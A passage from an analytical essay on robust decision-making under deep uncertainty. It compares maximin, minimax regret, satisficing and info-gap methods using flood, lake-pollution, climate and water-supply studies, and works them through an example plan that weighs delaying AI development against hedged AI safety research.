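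The simplest response is to run both rules and show both results, which doubles the number of runs. Another is to represent the uncertainty about the rule with a parameter k, for example by setting benefit equal to S^k for S up to 1. With k = 1 this is the proportional rule, and as k grows it approaches the threshold rule. At S = 0.75 the benefit is 0.75 when k is 1, 0.32 when k is 4, and about 0.003 when k is 20. The analyst can then sample k along with p and r.

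Steinmann notes that analysts usually handle structural uncertainty in this second way, and he argues that they should keep it apart from doubt about values. The example plan shows one reason. Every curve of the form S^k rises from 0 to 1, so sampling k can never produce the negative benefit that Forethought fears from a broken deal. An analyst has to think of that possibility and write a different formula for it.

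### Response curves in flood management

Flood engineers have used response curves for some time. Mens, Klijn and colleagues (2011), in *The meaning of system robustness for flood risk management*, define robustness as a system's ability to keep functioning under disturbances of variable and uncertain size. For a river valley, the curve plots flood damage against the river's flow. They compare the damage with a recovery threshold, the level beyond which the area would struggle to recover. They tried the idea on the Westerschelde, an estuary in the Netherlands, and found that it gave additional insight into how flood measures change the system's behaviour.

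Mens (2015), in *System Robustness Analysis in Support of Flood and Drought Risk Management*, describes two imaginary valleys. One has very high embankments with many people living behind them. It stays dry until the river rises above the embankments, and then the whole valley suddenly floods. The other is a natural valley with fewer people, where damage begins with smaller floods and grows gradually. She judges a curve of damage against disturbance size by the smallest disturbance that causes damage, by how gradually the damage then grows, and by whether it stays below the recovery threshold.

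These criteria fit the example plan well. Under the proportional rule, delay-first can lose a year before any benefit disappears, while hedged starts losing benefit at once, but more slowly. Under the threshold rule, delay-first is like the valley with the high embankments, losing nothing until the shortfall passes a limit and then losing its benefit abruptly.

Mens also explains why an average would hide the difference. A risk calculation counts ten deaths a year for a century as equal to a thousand deaths at once, though a society finds the second much harder to recover from. The curve has river flow on its axis, while a risk calculation needs probabilities, so people who disagree about how often extreme floods will come can still use the curve.

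A later study of the IJssel, a branch of the Rhine, shows that a safety measure can make a sudden jump in damage both less likely and larger. Mens and Klijn (2015), in *The added value of system robustness analysis for flood risk management*, compared the existing embankments with four alternatives. Raising the embankments to withstand a 5,000-year flood instead of a 1,250-year flood lowered the overall risk. But it increased the damage from any flood that occurred, because the river would be higher when an embankment broke and more water would pour through the gap. Strengthening the embankments so that water could flow over them without breaking them cut the risk most.

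Planners can sometimes change the shape of a curve. During the 2011 Mississippi flood, US Army engineers blew up levees to flood farmland and keep the water out of more populated areas. A research plan could do something similar by dividing the work into parts that are each useful alone. Suppose each quarter of the work in the example plan removed a quarter of the danger as soon as it was complete. Delay-first with p = 0.6 reaches S = 0.85, so its benefit would be 0.75 instead of the zero it gets under the threshold rule. Whether alignment research can be divided like this is an open question.

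Mens and Klijn simulated embankment failures at eight places along the IJssel and fed the water depths into a model of economic damage, so the shape of their curve came mostly from physics and property values. AI planners have no comparable simulator for the benefit of half-finished safety research, so they have to work out the shape by argument.

### When nobody knows where the threshold is

The threshold rule assumes the threshold is at S = 1, but a planner could believe a threshold exists without knowing where it is. Lempert and Collins (2007) studied this problem in *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, using a small simulation of a town beside a clear lake. The town gains from development that pollutes the lake with phosphorus. Above a concentration that nobody knows exactly, the lake suddenly turns cloudy and may stay that way.

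They compared the following ways of choosing how much pollution to allow:

- maximizing expected utility, which is the "predict, then act" approach;
- the precautionary principle, which favours preventing serious harm without waiting for proof;
- robust approaches, which either give up some of the best possible performance to be less sensitive to assumptions, satisfice over a wide range of futures, or keep options open.

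The robust approaches all led to similar strategies. Lempert and Collins concluded that these approaches keep the spirit of the precautionary principle while fixing some of its shortcomings. They also found that robust strategies may be preferable to optimal ones when uncertainty is deep enough and the town has a rich enough set of options.

*Lab 4* (2025), an exercise from the university course ENGS 199.20, describes the model in enough detail to follow by hand. Each year's phosphorus is a fifth of the previous year's, plus 0.1 from natural sources, plus whatever the town adds. Once the concentration passes the threshold, the lake also recycles 0.25 a year. The town gains one point for each unit of pollution it allows and loses ten points for every year the lake is cloudy. It believes the threshold is between 0.3 and 0.9, probably near 0.8.

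If the town trusts that belief completely, its best strategy is to allow pollution of 0.31 in the first year and increase it from there. The lake starts at 0.125, so after one year it reaches 0.2 × 0.125 + 0.1 + 0.31 = 0.435. That is safe if the threshold is 0.9, but if the threshold is 0.3, the lake is already cloudy. Stopping all pollution would not clear it, because a cloudy lake with no pollution settles at (0.1 + 0.25)/0.8 = 0.44, above 0.3.

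The exercise compared this bold strategy with a cautious one that starts at 0.01 and rises slowly. The scores add up points over 100 years and give later years less weight.

| True threshold | Bold strategy | Cautious strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 15 | 7 |
| 0.3 | −311 | −17 |

Caution loses 8 points if the threshold is high, and boldness loses 293 if it is low. If 0.9 and 0.3 were the only possible thresholds, the town should be bold only if it thought the high one was about 37 times as likely as the low one (293/8). These figures come from the exercise, whose instructor could not fully reproduce the original results and had to guess the cautious strategy's settings from a graph, so the exact ratio matters less than the large difference between the two losses.

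That lopsidedness probably explains part of the agreement among the robust approaches. When a cloudy lake does much more harm than extra development does good, any method that gives weight to bad futures will favor small steps. Singh, Reed and Keller (2015), in *Many-objective robust decision making for managing an ecosystem*, also found that the strategy with the highest expected utility did much worse under deep uncertainty, but they used a version of the same lake problem.

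The example plan gives a less one-sided result. Suppose the threshold rule is right but the danger disappears at some smaller share of the work than S = 1. With r = 1, the delay that each variant needs is:

| Share of the work that removes the danger | Delay-first needs | Hedged needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 years | 4 years |
| 0.75 | 2 years | 2 years |
| 0.5 | 1 year | no delay |

If the threshold is above 0.75, the delay-first plan can succeed with a shorter agreement, and if it is below 0.75, the hedged plan can. A planner who doesn't know which is true can add the threshold to the uncertainties, with p and r, and run the futures again.

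## Scoring robustness, and why the scores disagree

A response curve shows how a plan performs at every size of shortfall, but if two plans' curves cross, neither plan is better at every size. The proportional curves of delay-first and hedged cross at two years of delay. To choose between them, a planner has to decide which futures should count most. Analysts usually build that decision into a robustness score, and different scores can rank the same two plans in opposite orders.

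### The formulas

As before, u(i, j) is the result of plan *i* in future *j*. There are n futures and no probabilities.

- Maximin, which Abraham Wald proposed in 1950, scores a plan by its worst result: the minimum over *j* of u(i, j). The planner chooses the plan with the highest score.
- Minimax regret, from Leonard Savage in 1951, starts from hindsight. The regret of plan *i* in future *j* is the best result any available plan has in that future minus the result of plan *i*, or max over *k* of u(k, j) − u(i, j). A plan's score is its largest regret, and the planner chooses the plan with the lowest score.
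- The satisficing share is the number of futures in which u(i, j) is at least some minimum m, divided by n. Many analysts call this the domain criterion. The planner chooses the plan with the highest share.
- The equal-weight average adds up a plan's results and divides by n. It follows Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, that someone with no reason to think one case likelier than another should treat them as equally likely.

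### Scoring the example plan

The table shows the regret of each variant for the five values of p with r = 1 under the two benefit rules. One rule makes benefit proportional to the work done, and the other gives no benefit for unfinished work.

| p | Delay-first, proportional | Hedged, proportional | Delay-first, threshold | Hedged, threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.125 | 0 | 1 |
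| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For example, with no delay and proportional benefit, the hedged plan achieves 0.5 and the delay-first plan achieves 0.25, so choosing delay-first has a regret of 0.25. The next table gives all the scores.

| Score | Delay-first | Hedged | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst result, proportional | 0.25 | 0.5 | Hedged |
| Worst result, threshold | 0 | 0 | Tie |
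| Largest regret, proportional | 0.25 | 0.125 | Hedged |
| Largest regret, threshold | 0 | 1 | Delay-first |
| Share of futures with S ≥ 1 | 2/5 | 1/5 | Delay-first |
| Share of futures with S ≥ 0.75 | 3/5 | 3/5 | Tie |
| Share of futures with S ≥ 0.5 | 4/5 | 5/5 | Hedged |
| Average, proportional | 0.7 | 0.75 | Hedged |
| Average, threshold | 0.4 | 0.2 | Delay-first |

Changing the benefit rule reverses the result for regret and for the average. The satisficing share doesn't need a benefit rule, but it needs a minimum, and changing that minimum reverses the result in the same way. A planner who insists on finished work should choose delay-first, and one who would accept half of it should choose hedged. Two people who agree on the model, the futures and the formula could therefore still disagree about which variant is robust.

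The two variants tie on maximin under the threshold rule because both fail when there is no delay. Such ties occur whenever one future defeats every plan. If an analyst added a future in which dangerous AI arrives next month, every plan that needs a year would get the same worst result, so maximin would rank good plans no higher than useless ones. Regret scores are less affected, because every plan has zero regret in a future where all of them fail.

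Regret has a different weakness, because a plan's score depends on which other plans are on the list. In the earlier example, the car takes 20 minutes on a clear road and 70 in a jam, and the train always takes 40. The car's largest regret is 30 minutes (in a jam) and the train's is 20 (on a clear road), so minimax regret selects the train. If a tunnel opens that takes 5 minutes when clear and 90 in a jam, the train's regret on a clear road rises to 35 minutes. The car's largest regret is still 30, in the jam, so minimax regret now selects the car. The tunnel has the largest regret, 50 minutes in a jam, so the rule doesn't select it, but adding it to the list changed the choice between the other two.

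The scores also depend on which futures the analyst includes. If the planner were sure of at least one year of delay and dropped p = 0, the largest regret under the proportional rule would be 0.125 for both variants. Hedged does better on regret only because the analyst included the future with no delay.

### What comparisons of the scores have found

The same reversals occur in real studies. In *How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?*, Herman, Reed and colleagues (2015) used the water supply of the Research Triangle region in North Carolina as a test case. They separated four choices that analysts make: how to generate plans, sample futures, measure robustness, and find the uncertainties that matter most. Different choices led them to select substantially different plans.

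The utilities in the region had to decide, among other things, how low their reservoirs could get before they restricted water use or bought water from each other. *Problem framing challenges for water systems planning under change* (Reed and Herman, 2016) lists their stated requirements: reliability above 99 percent, restrictions in fewer than 20 percent of years, and worst-case costs below 5 percent. Only one of the measures compared led to a plan that met all three, and it was a satisficing measure based on several requirements at once. This is partly by design, since a score built from the utilities' requirements ought to find plans that meet them. Still, an analyst who used any of the other measures would have given the utilities a "robust" plan that failed their stated requirements.

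In *Robustness Metrics*, McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018) break every score into three operations to explain why the scores disagree. First, the analyst leaves each result as it is, turns it into regret, or marks it as a pass or fail. Second, the analyst chooses which futures to use, such as only the worst one or all of them. Third, the analyst combines the results into one number, for example by averaging them. Maximin leaves the results as they are and uses only the worst. The satisficing share marks each result as a pass or fail and averages them across all futures. Two scores are more likely to rank two plans the same way if the scores share these operations and if one plan is consistently ahead of the other across futures. If one plan does better than another in every future, none of the four scores above can rank it lower, so they can only disagree about plans whose curves cross.

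They tested this on 72 plans for the water supply of Adelaide in Australia, 19 ways of operating Lake Como in Italy, and 11 flood plans for an imaginary Dutch river. For each pair of plans in a case, they checked whether two scores ranked the plans in the same order. The table shows the percentage of pairs on which the scores agreed. Maximax, in the last row, scores a plan by its best result.

| Scores compared | Adelaide, water supply | Como, flooding | Como, irrigation | Dutch river, damage | Dutch river, casualties |
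|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin and minimax regret | 46 | 98 | 90 | 98 | 89 |
| Maximin and equal-weight average | 41 | 95 | 90 | 98 | 100 |
| Maximax and minimax regret | 92 | 50 | 78 | 96 | 71 |

In Adelaide, maximin and minimax regret agreed on which of two plans was more robust 46 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from tossing a coin. On the Dutch river, the choice between them made little difference. These percentages count a disagreement over two nearly identical plans the same as one over two very different plans, so a water manager cannot tell from the 46 percent how much worse the wrong choice would be.

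In another odd result from Adelaide, minimax regret agreed with maximax, the most optimistic score, on 92 percent of pairs, even though McPhail and colleagues class minimax regret as highly risk-averse, alongside maximin. The example plan shows how this can happen. Under the threshold rule, both variants fail in the bad futures, so the only regret comes from missing out on success when p is 0.75, a good future. If all of the plans are bad in the worst futures, minimizing regret mostly means trying not to miss out on success in the good ones.

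They advise choosing the score to suit the decision. A city that must not run out of water has a hard requirement, so it should use a satisficing score. If it also wants to avoid building an expensive plant it turns out not to need, regret fits better because it measures the overspending. The worse the consequences of failure, the more weight the score should give to bad futures. They left out info-gap robustness because it measures distance from a single expected future.

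Another option is to use several scores. *How robust is a robust policy?* compared five on policies for moving Europe's energy system toward sustainability, and found that each captured a different aspect of robustness. Scoring a policy's average result separately from how much its results vary was particularly useful. In the example plan with proportional benefit, the hedged policy has a higher average and its results vary less, ranging from 0.5 to 1 instead of from 0.25 to 1. When one policy has the better average and the other varies less, a single combined score would hide the trade-off.

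### Minimax regret across a hundred climate models

*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (Rennels, Errickson and colleagues, July 2026) applies minimax regret to uncertainty about the form of the model. The study combines published components into 100 complete models of the climate and the economy, one for each combination of five scenarios of population and growth, two climate models, two versions of the cost of cutting emissions, and five estimates of the damage from warming.

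For each model they calculated the best path of emissions cuts, which gave them 100 candidate policies. They ran every policy in every model and recorded its regret, the gap between its result and the result of the policy designed for that model. Then they chose the policy whose largest regret across the 100 models was smallest. It cuts net emissions to zero by 2050, while about 80 percent of the candidates get there after 2050 and 30 percent after 2100. Under the chosen policy, peak warming averages 2.2°C across the models and never exceeds 2.6°C. Across all the policies it averages 2.6°C and reaches 5°C in the worst combination of policy and model.

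The result arises because emitting too much carbon caused more regret than emitting too little. Policies that emitted about 500 billion tonnes more than the best amount had about four times the average regret of policies that emitted 500 billion tonnes less, and about fifteen times the largest regret. The lake problem has a similar asymmetry, since polluting too much led to far greater losses than polluting too little. Most of the very high regrets came from models in which warming permanently slows economic growth, so losses build up each year. Only one of the five damage estimates works this way, and it appears in 20 of the 100 models. An economist who thinks that estimate is wrong could reasonably ask for the study to be rerun without it, and minimax regret might then favour a slower path. The policies also never adjust as people learn more, and adjusting would lower the cost of starting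 with either a fast or a slow path.

Rennels and colleagues compared their choice with a policy that gives all 100 models equal weight and maximizes average welfare. That policy reaches zero emissions nearly thirty years later than theirs. They conclude that averaging over models leads to weaker climate policy than trying to limit regret does.

The comparison is less clear than it looks. The candidate with the smallest *average* regret also reaches zero emissions in 2050, but minimizing average regret is the same rule as maximizing the equal-weight average. A plan's average regret is the average of the best available results minus the plan's own average, and the average of the best results is the same for every plan. In the example plan with proportional benefit, the best results average 0.775, so the average regret is 0.775 − 0.7 = 0.075 for delay-first and 0.775 − 0.75 = 0.025 for hedged.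 Hedged is better by 0.05 on both scores.

Two versions of one rule gave dates almost thirty years apart, probably because they were applied to different lists of policies. The policy with the smallest average regret came from the 100 candidates, each designed for a single model. The researchers designed the equal-weight policy for all of the models together and did not include it among the candidates. If they had included it and scored it in the same way, it should have had the smallest average regret. Some of the thirty years may therefore reflect the list of candidates rather than aversion to regret. Scoring the equal-weight policy alongside the others, and comparing its largest regret with theirs, would show how much.

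### Is robustness a norm of its own?

*Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, raises the possibility that methods such as RDM offer a new criterion of rightness, meaning an account of what makes a decision the right one. On a more modest view, they are procedures that help institutions make good decisions, and a decision is still good because of its expected value. Many people who run RDM studies need only the modest view, because they choose a score with the parties when they frame the problem and use it to bring out trade-offs, not to give a final ranking.

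In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) examine the more ambitious claim as it applies to long-term policy. They assess robust satisficing, the norm that planners should look for a plan whose results are good enough over a wide range of futures, instead of the plan with the highest expected value.

The case for it is strongest where probabilities would be mostly invented. With proportional benefit and r = 1, the example plan's hedged variant has the higher expected value if

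2 × P(no delay) + P(one year) > P(three years),

where P is the probability of each length of delay. The other two lengths drop out because the variants tie there. Someone who makes up these three numbers gets a definite answer, but the answer is only as good as the numbers. A planner who has no idea what they are may still know that half the safety work is the least that would be any use, and that hedged delivers it in all five futures.

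#### Do equal weights bring the probabilities back?

The main objection is that this planner has used probabilities without saying so. Counting futures gives each the same weight, so the satisficing share is the plan's expected value when every future is equally likely and a plan is worth 1 if it meets the minimum and 0 if it doesn't. If the planner believes the futures are equally likely, robust satisficing is only a crude version of the standard method. If not, it is hard to see why the count should matter. Mogensen and Thorstad discuss the challenge that the norm may seem plausible only because people tacitly rely on the probabilities that deep uncertainty is supposed to rule out.

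The ranking under equal weights also depends on how the analyst divides up the futures. Suppose the agreement could end after three years in four different ways, and the analyst lists these as four futures instead of one, making eight in total. With proportional benefit, delay-first then averages 6.5/8 = 0.81 and hedged averages 6.375/8 = 0.80, so delay-first overtakes hedged only because the analyst split one future into four.

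One reply is that some comparisons don't depend on the weights. With r = 1, hedged reaches S = 0.5 in every future in which delay-first does, and also in the future with no delay. Hedged is therefore at least as likely to reach 0.5, whatever probabilities someone puts on the five futures. In the same way, delay-first is at least as likely to reach S = 1. The counts of 5/5 against 4/5, and 2/5 against 1/5, reflect these facts, which hold even if the futures aren't equally likely. The weights matter when each plan succeeds in some future where the other fails. If r can vary and the minimum is S = 0.6, hedged passes and delay-first fails at p = 0.25 and r = 1 (0.625 against 0.5), while hedged fails and delay-first passes at p = 0.8 and r = 0.65 (0.585 against 0.68). The planner then has to weigh one region of futures against another, and the objection applies in full.

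Another reply is to count the probability distributions that people actually defend, instead of futures, and look for a plan with a good enough expected value under most of them. For example, three advisers might defend different distributions for the length of the delay in the example plan.

| Adviser | Chances of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 years of delay | Delay-first, expected benefit | Hedged, expected benefit |
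|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeful | 0, 10, 20, 40 and 30% | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Undecided | 20% each | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Doubtful | 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0% | 0.50 | 0.625 |

If an expected benefit of 0.6 is good enough, the hedged plan reaches it under all three advisers' forecasts and the delay-first plan under two. The hedged plan's expected benefit is 0.04 lower than the delay-first plan's if the hopeful adviser is right and 0.125 higher if the doubtful one is. The planner can compare the plans this way without deciding whose forecast is best.

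Mogensen and Thorstad also draw motivation from voting theory, which makes sense in the case of the advisers. In approval voting, each voter approves of as many candidates as they like, and the candidate with the most approvals wins. Choosing the plan that is good enough for the most advisers is the same procedure. Counting each adviser equally is a way of treating people fairly, so it needn't imply that each is equally likely to be right. Giving a vote to each row in a table of futures makes much less sense, because an analyst can create as many rows as they want.

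Defenders of expected value can still object that the vote depends on who is invited, since a planner could choose ten hopeful forecasters and one doubtful one. They can also argue that a planner who trusts the three advisers equally should average their forecasts. Averaging gives expected benefits of 0.70 for delay-first and about 0.75 for hedged, which leads to the same choice in this case. But the average hides the doubtful adviser's 0.50, which might matter to a government that needs the support of all three.

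#### Why stop at good enough?

Mogensen and Thorstad take up a separate challenge, that even if robustness matters, planners need not settle for a good enough result. They could instead optimize in a way that takes robustness into account, as minimax regret does. Satisficing ignores some differences between the example plan's two variants. With a minimum of S = 0.75, each variant passes in three of the five futures, so the satisficing share gives no reason to prefer either. But with three years of delay, only delay-first finishes the work, and with no delay, hedged does twice as much work as delay-first.

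Satisficing is easiest to defend when the minimum reflects a real requirement, such as a regulator's limit or the amount of water a city needs from its reservoir. The city gains little from a reservoir that holds more than that. The objection is strong when the minimum is only a convenient round number, because moving it from 0.5 to 1 reversed the choice between the two variants.

AI safety may have a real minimum, since much of the work aims to avoid losing control of AI permanently. But nobody knows how much work is enough, so any minimum for S is a guess and should be treated as one of the uncertainties. Expected-value theorists would add that they can handle a real minimum too, by giving any result below it a value of zero, as the threshold rule does. The remaining disagreement with them is then about probabilities. For anyone who accepts the proportional rule, the inequality above reduces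 the choice to how the chance of a three-year delay compares with the chances of a one-year delay and no delay.

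## Info-gap analysis: how wrong the best estimate may be before the plan fails

All the scores above depend on a list of futures, and changing the list can change which plan scores best. Info-gap analysis starts from a single future, the planner's best estimate, and measures how wrong that estimate can be before the plan falls short of its minimum acceptable result. The method comes from engineering, where a designer may know roughly what load a structure will carry but not how likely heavier loads are.

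Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on Robustness and Opportuneness* (2020) starts with a beam supported at each end. Suppose the beam is 4 metres long and breaks if the bending moment, a measure of how hard the load bends it, exceeds 400 newton-metres. It can carry an even load of 8 × 400/4² = 200 newtons per metre. If the engineer expects 150, the beam's robustness is 50 newtons per metre, which is how much heavier the load can be along the whole beam before the beam breaks. Shortening the beam to 3 metres raises the load it can carry to about 356 and its robustness to about 206. The engineer can compare the two designs without knowing the probability of any load.

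### Three parts and two formulas

An info-gap analysis has three parts:

- The system model calculates the result of a decision for given values of the uncertain quantities. In the example plan, this is the pair of formulas for S, the share of the needed safety work that gets done.
- The performance requirement is the minimum result that the planner will accept, written m.
- The uncertainty model is a family of sets around the best estimate. The set U(α) contains every value that differs from the estimate by no more than α. When α is 0 it contains only the estimate, and each larger set contains all the smaller ones.

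The planner does not have to say how large α could be and makes no claim about the largest error that could happen, though some quantities have natural limits. For example, a delay can't be negative.

Let q be the decision, x the uncertain quantities, and S(q, x) the result. The robustness of a decision is

robustness(q, m) = max { α : min over x in U(α) of S(q, x) ≥ m }.

For each value of α, the planner finds the worst result in U(α). The robustness is the largest α for which that result is at least m. If the plan misses the minimum even when the estimate is exactly right, its robustness is 0.

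A second formula covers good surprises. Let w be a windfall, a result much better than the minimum. Then

opportuneness(q, w) = min { α : max over x in U(α) of S(q, x) ≥ w }.

Opportuneness is the smallest error in the best estimate that would make a windfall possible, though not certain. A planner wants large robustness and small opportuneness, because when opportuneness is small, a little luck could be enough for a windfall.

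### Running it on the example plan

Suppose the planner's best estimate is that everything goes as planned, so p and r are both 1. Each may fall short by any fraction up to α. S falls whenever p or r falls, so the worst case is that both fall short by the full α. Putting 1 − α in place of p and r gives

- delay-first: S = (1 − α)(5 − 4α)/4
- hedged: S = (1 − α)(2 − α)/2

If the planner requires the work to be finished, m is 1. For delay-first, α then solves (1 − α)(5 − 4α) = 4, or 4α² − 9α + 1 = 0, which gives α = 0.117. The plan still succeeds if the delay and the research productivity are both 11.7 percent lower than expected. If only one falls short, the plan still succeeds with up to a quarter less delay or a fifth less productivity. The hedged variant has a robustness of 0, because it finishes the work only if neither falls short.

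| Minimum S | Robustness, delay-first | Robustness, hedged |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.117 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.177 |
| 0.5 | 0.407 | 0.382 |
| 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.610 | 0.634 |
| 0.125 | 0.75 | 0.793 |

A planner can increase robustness, the tolerance for error in the best estimate, only by accepting a lower minimum. Accepting three-quarters of the work instead of all of it roughly doubles the robustness of delay-first, from 0.117 to 0.25.

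A plan's predicted result always has zero robustness. Delay-first should reach 1.25 and hedged should reach 1, but any shortfall would break a promise to deliver those amounts. Ben-Haim calls this property zeroing, and it is his main objection to choosing the plan with the best predicted outcome. Someone who prefers delay-first because 1.25 is more than 1 is comparing results that neither variant can be relied on to deliver.

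### What the crossing tells a planner

The two robustness curves cross at a minimum of 0.375, which is a year and a half of the four years of work. Both variants have a robustness of 0.5 there, because the delay at α = 0.5 is two years, and the variants always tie at a two-year delay, whatever the productivity.

A planner who needs more than 0.375 should therefore choose delay-first, and one who can manage with less should choose hedged. Delay-first suits the more demanding planner, even though hedging is supposed to be the careful choice. A high minimum can be met only if errors are small, and then the delay stays long enough for delay-first to do better. Hedged does better only when errors are so large that both variants leave most of the work undone.

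Below the crossing, the hedged plan is ahead by only a few hundredths. At m = 1, the delay-first plan can tolerate some error, while the hedged plan can tolerate none. On this analysis alone, the case for hedging is weak unless a planner thinks that a quarter of the work would be worth having and that p and r could both fall by more than half.

Opportuneness can help a planner choose between variants that are nearly tied on robustness. Suppose research could also go faster than planned, so r can be as high as 1 + α, while p still can't exceed 1. To reach S = 1.5, delay-first needs 1.25(1 + α) = 1.5, so α = 0.2, while hedged needs 1 + α = 1.5, so α = 0.5. A planner with a minimum of exactly 0.375, who finds the two variants equally robust, might choose delay-first because it needs a much smaller speedup.

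### The innovation dilemma

Delay-first looks better on the best estimate but loses more when the estimate is wrong. Ben-Haim calls a choice like this an innovation dilemma, because new technologies often have both traits. For example, a farmer expects 10 tonnes per hectare from a new seed and 7 from the old one. The new seed has had fewer trials, so its yield could fall by up to 10α and the old seed's by up to 4α. If the farmer needs a yield of at least m, the robustness is (10 − m)/10 for the new seed and (7 − m)/4 for the old one.

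| The farmer needs | New seed | Old seed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 tonnes | 0.2 | 0 |
| 6 tonnes | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| 5 tonnes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 tonnes | 0.6 | 0.75 |

A farmer who must harvest 6 tonnes to repay a loan is safer with the new seed, and one who needs only 4 tonnes to feed a family is safer with the old one.

Ben-Haim (2008), in *Info-Gap Economics*, proves a general version of this for linear models in which the best and worst results move away from the estimate in proportion to α. The robustness curves of two options cross if and only if the option with the better estimate is also more sensitive to error. If it is less sensitive, it is more robust at every minimum. The example plan is not linear, because its formulas multiply r by p, but its curves cross for the same reason. For small errors, delay-first, which has the better estimate, loses 2.25 of S per unit of α, while hedged loses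 1.5.

Neither "always try to improve" nor "leave it alone if it works" is therefore a good rule for every planner. In *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, Ben-Haim gives the extreme case of someone who knows exactly what the familiar option will deliver. Keeping that option is certain to succeed if what it delivers is enough, and certain to fail if not, in which case changing can't be worse. The person can therefore choose without any probabilities for the new option, as long as they know what is enough.

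For the example plan, that is the hard part, because the minimum is itself a guess and it decides which variant is more robust.

### The charge that the analysis is local

Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician in Melbourne, has campaigned against info-gap theory since 2006 and calls it a "voodoo decision theory". His main criticism, on his web page *Robust decision making in the face of severe uncertainty*, is that under severe uncertainty the estimate is a wild guess, so an analyst who explores only the possibilities near it learns little about the rest. He compares this to judging Australia's resilience by studying Melbourne and the area right around it.

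He gives an example with one uncertain quantity u, which can be any real number, and two decisions that succeed when their result is at least 0. Decision A's result is 1 + 6u² − 6|u|, and decision B's is 0.2 − 4u². (His page has |u| in place of 6|u|, probably a misprint, since A would then never fail, which contradicts his description.) A fails only when |u| is between about 0.21 and 0.79, while B fails whenever |u| is above about 0.22. If the best estimate is u = 0, info-gap robustness is 0.21 for A and 0.22 for B, so by this measure the analyst should prefer B, even though B fails for almost all values of u.

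This case depends on A recovering after it fails. The example plan never recovers, because a shorter delay or slower research always means less work done, but a milder form of the problem affects it. At a minimum of S = 0.5, delay-first is slightly more robust than hedged (0.407 against 0.382). Yet if p can be anything from 0 to 1 and r anything from 0.5 to 1, hedged reaches 0.5 in about 61 percent of the futures and delay-first in about 56 percent. The futures in which only hedged succeeds mostly combine a very short delay with normal research. These are far from the estimate of p = 1, so they don't count toward hedged's info-gap score.

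The choice of estimate matters even more. In the next table, the minimum stays at 0.5 and the expected productivity at 1, but the delay the planner expects varies.

| Expected delay | Robustness, delay-first | Robustness, hedged |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 0.407 | 0.382 |
| 3 years | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 2 years | 0.219 | 0.268 |
| 1 year | 0 | 0.172 |

Delay-first is more robust only if the planner expects more than three years of delay. AI planners could easily overestimate the delay by using a plan's target as their estimate. Five of Plan A's authors, for example, gave their deal only a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening. An info-gap analysis centred on the full delay would measure how far events could fall short of an outcome that the planners themselves do not expect.

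The planner also has to decide how to compare errors in different quantities. The calculations above treat a 10 percent shortfall in the delay as equal in size to a 10 percent shortfall in productivity. If the planner thinks the delay is twice as uncertain, so that p falls by 2α when r falls by α, the curves cross at 0.5625 instead of 0.375. Hedged then becomes the more robust choice at a minimum of 0.5, although the plan and the estimate have not changed.

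*Fooled by Local Robustness* (Sniedovich, 2012) presented this criticism to risk analysts. Ben-Haim replied in the same issue of *Risk Analysis* that Sniedovich had missed the point, because info-gap analysis is for cases in which nobody knows the maximum error. The analyst can be confident only near the estimate if the robustness is small, and over a wide range if it is large, but has to judge whether a given robustness is large.

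That answers part of the charge. A robustness of 0.9 would cover nearly everything that could happen to the example plan, so it would be odd to call that analysis local. But to decide whether 0.4 is large, the planner needs some idea of how wrong the estimate is likely to be, and under deep uncertainty people may disagree about that. Some users of the method have added an assumption about it. For example, Sniedovich quotes a 2009 flood study by Hall and Harvey that assumes values become less likely the further they are from the estimate. This assumption makes the method much easier to defend, but it is a claim about likelihood, which info-gap theory was supposed to do without.

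Sniedovich's alternative also has a drawback. In *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010), he discusses a study of how many surveys without a sighting conservation managers should carry out before declaring an invasive species eradicated. He accepts distance from the estimate as a sensible measure of robustness when the estimates are very good, but suggests that it may be best to ignore very poor estimates, in which case the most robust choice is a single survey.

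An invented example shows what this leaves out. Suppose each survey after the first costs 1, wrongly declaring eradication costs 100, and the budget for the expected total is 10. One survey stays within budget if the chance that the species is still there is at most 10 percent, and five surveys do if it is at most 6 percent, so one survey looks more robust. But suppose that chance starts at 100 percent and halves with each survey that finds nothing. It is then 50 percent after one survey and about 3 percent after five, so five surveys stay within budget and one does not. Even a rough estimate that more searching makes a hidden species less likely is therefore worth keeping.

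The table of expected delays suggests that a planner should repeat the info-gap calculation for every estimate that someone defends and see where the choice changes, rather than rely on one calculation or discard the best estimate.

### Whether it is only maximin

Sniedovich also says that info-gap theory is not new. In a review of info-gap publications, Sniedovich (2011) says he proved in 2008 that info-gap robustness is a simple case of Wald's maximin, the rule that scores a plan by its worst result. His working paper *Risk Analysis 101* traces info-gap robustness to the "radius of stability", a measure from about 1960 of how far a system can move from its normal state before it becomes unstable.

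Info-gap analysis can be described as a maximin game. The planner names a variant and an error α, and an opponent then picks the worst p and r within that error. The planner scores α if the result still meets the minimum, and 0 if it doesn't. With delay-first and a minimum of 1, naming α = 0.1 scores 0.1 because the worst S is 1.035, while naming 0.2 scores 0 because the worst S is 0.84. The best worst-case score is 0.117, which equals the info-gap robustness. Sniedovich is right about the mathematics, and he reports that two users of info-gap, Beresford-Smith and Thompson, conceded the point in 2009.

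Ben-Haim stresses that to use maximin in the ordinary way, a planner must name the worst case, which is often the least reliable part of anyone's knowledge, whereas info-gap requires the planner to name a minimum result. He also points out that the two methods can recommend different decisions. In the example plan, suppose p and r could each be as low as 0.4 but no lower. The worst result is then 0.26 for delay-first and 0.28 for hedged, so maximin selects hedged. An info-gap planner who needs S = 0.75 would choose delay-first, which has a robustness of 0.25, compared with 0.177 for hedged.

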